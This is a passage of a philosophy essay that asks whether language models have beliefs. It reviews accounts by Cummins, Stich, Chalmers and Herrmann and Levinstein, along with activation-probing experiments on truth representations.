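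On Cummins's account, a language model's weights alone hold no belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, because no token in them means "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". If the model writes that sentence while reasoning, it has a token that it can use as a premise. It is more doubtful that the model assesses evidence. A user may persuade it that a museum has moved to another city, but Herrmann and Levinstein note that each new conversation starts with the model in the same state, so the revision does not carry over. Training changes the weights permanently, but errors can drive those changes without the model judging any evidence, as with the visual system's assumption about light.

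Stich's and Schwitzgebel's accounts give more support for ascribing beliefs to the model, because a fact it has learned from many forms of text can affect what it says about flights, hotels and French history. Neither account gives the same support when the model has learned about a celebrity only from sentences in one order. For Stich, that information would be closer to a subdoxastic state, since it leads to one kind of answer and little else. Whether a language model is *aware* of anything is a further question, and researchers can currently test at most whether it can report the information it holds.

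On Chandler's account, what a model's belief is about depends on the function that training gives its answers. If the function is to predict text, the answer "Paris" relies on people writing "Paris" after such words, and the belief is about writing. If later training rewarded true answers, the belief is more plausibly about the tower. Chalmers also asks whether a language model's attitudes concern words or the world, and calls the question tricky. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a system trained only to predict text may still track the truth as a means to that end, just as evolution rewarded reproduction and produced animals that get many facts right. This is a good reply to those who say that such a model cannot have beliefs, but it doesn't settle the matter for an account like Chandler's, which takes a belief's content from the end the system was trained for and not from the means.

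### Proposals for language models

Chalmers wants researchers to interpret AI systems by their propositional attitudes, not only by the concepts active in them. If a model's activations involve the concepts *kill* and *humans*, it matters a great deal whether the content is "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and whether that content is a goal, a prediction or a supposition. He proposes aiming for "thought logging", in which one system lists another's attitudes as they change. In his sample log, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a credence of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, and makes that move its next goal. A similar log for CHESS would record each queen move as it came up. If it listed only active states, it would have no entry that the queen should come out early, which is what an opponent would most like to know.

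A log that also listed dispositional states would be endless, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests recording only the most significant dispositional states, or searching for those that meet some criterion.

Chalmers places a neural network's occurrent attitudes in its activations and its dispositional attitudes in its weights. On this view, a fact held only in weights can be a belief in the way that a sleeping person's knowledge of France is. But the weights also hold whatever makes a model put adjectives before nouns, and the weights of the horse classifier link a watermark to the word "horse". If everything in the weights were a dispositional belief, the classifier would believe something about watermarks, and Stich's distinction would disappear. So Chalmers needs a condition on how the network can use the information, as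 well as where it is stored.

He says theories of mental content mostly appeal to the information a state carries about its causes, to the use the system makes of that information, or to both. Tracing and editing experiments rely almost entirely on use, and they show how limited that use can be. Besides the failure of edits to work in reverse, he mentions that an edited model can treat "cheese" and the French "fromage" quite separately, which suggests that the edit attaches to a word more than to an idea. When a model's answers vary with the wording of the question, he suggests treating the model as Schwitzgebel treats people who are in between believing and not believing.

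Chalmers also extends the idea of an attitude to systems that may have no minds, so that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. He thinks there are several notions close to belief, and that arguments over which one is really belief are partly verbal. But a thermostat has a part that registers the temperature and a setting for the target, while CHESS has nothing comparable for its queen, so even the extended notion does not obviously cover it.

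Herrmann and Levinstein take a more practical approach. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model has no use for money. Researchers can instead look inside it, so they ask whether a model marks sentences as true or false in its activations and uses those marks in deciding what to write. They propose four requirements for calling such a mark belief-like, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

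- **Accuracy**: the marks are mostly right about things that the model should know.
- **Coherence**: they roughly obey logic and probability, and rewording a sentence does not change them.
- **Uniformity**: the same method of reading them works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- **Use**: the model relies on them in producing its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein show why no single requirement is enough for ascribing beliefs to a model. Azaria and Mitchell had trained a classifier to predict from a model's activations whether a sentence was true, and it was right more than 80% of the time on common facts. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but none with "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the classifier had picked up something that merely correlated with truth in the original set. Testing for coherence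 would have exposed this, because the probabilities of a sentence and its negation should add up to 1, and a classifier that gives them 0.9 and 0.6 fails the test. But coherence alone is too weak, because the claims that are true in a consistent work of fiction are also coherent.

Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity, since the pattern marking truth differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. Their evidence on use is more encouraging, because altering the supposed marks changed whether the model classified a statement as true. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) ran a similar experiment with short stories. In one, a barista fills a jug with oat milk and does not see a colleague replace it with almond milk. From the activations of Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, they could often tell whether a statement was true in the story and whether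 the barista thought it was true. Shifting the activations towards "she thinks so, but it is false" raised the model's score on questions about mistaken characters from 33% to 66%, but lowered its score on questions about characters who were not mistaken from 95% to 85%. Because this information was in the prompt, the experiment is not evidence about facts in weights.

Knowledge held only in weights cannot meet Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements by itself, because a weight does not mark any sentence as true. But weights can produce an activation that meets them. If a model is given "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", its weights may produce an activation that marks the sentence as true, fits the marks on related sentences and affects the answer. The requirements then pick out something like an occurrent judgement. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't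 need inner representations. They chose one that does because researchers can measure representations in a language model, and because the model's behaviour alone is a poor guide.

A rule that the weights carry out could be as separate from what the model marks as true as a linguist's ability to speak English is from the same linguist's theory of it. For example, a language model can mark "English adjectives usually come before their nouns" as true because it has read grammar books, and it also puts adjectives before nouns. To test whether the two are separate, an experimenter could train a model on many documents that claim, in ordinary English, that adjectives follow their nouns. If the model then repeated the claim but still wrote "a red car", the rule it carries out would not depend on what it marks as true. Even if the model passed all four requirements for the sentence about adjectives,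 we would learn nothing about that rule.

### The argument that there are no beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if the human mind works like a certain kind of neural network, with no separate inner item for each belief, then beliefs as we ordinarily understand them do not exist, a position known as eliminativism. If most of the information such networks have is inexplicit, that supports the claim that they lack such items. But the argument also assumes that beliefs must be inner items, which Dennett, Schwitzgebel and Chandler all reject.
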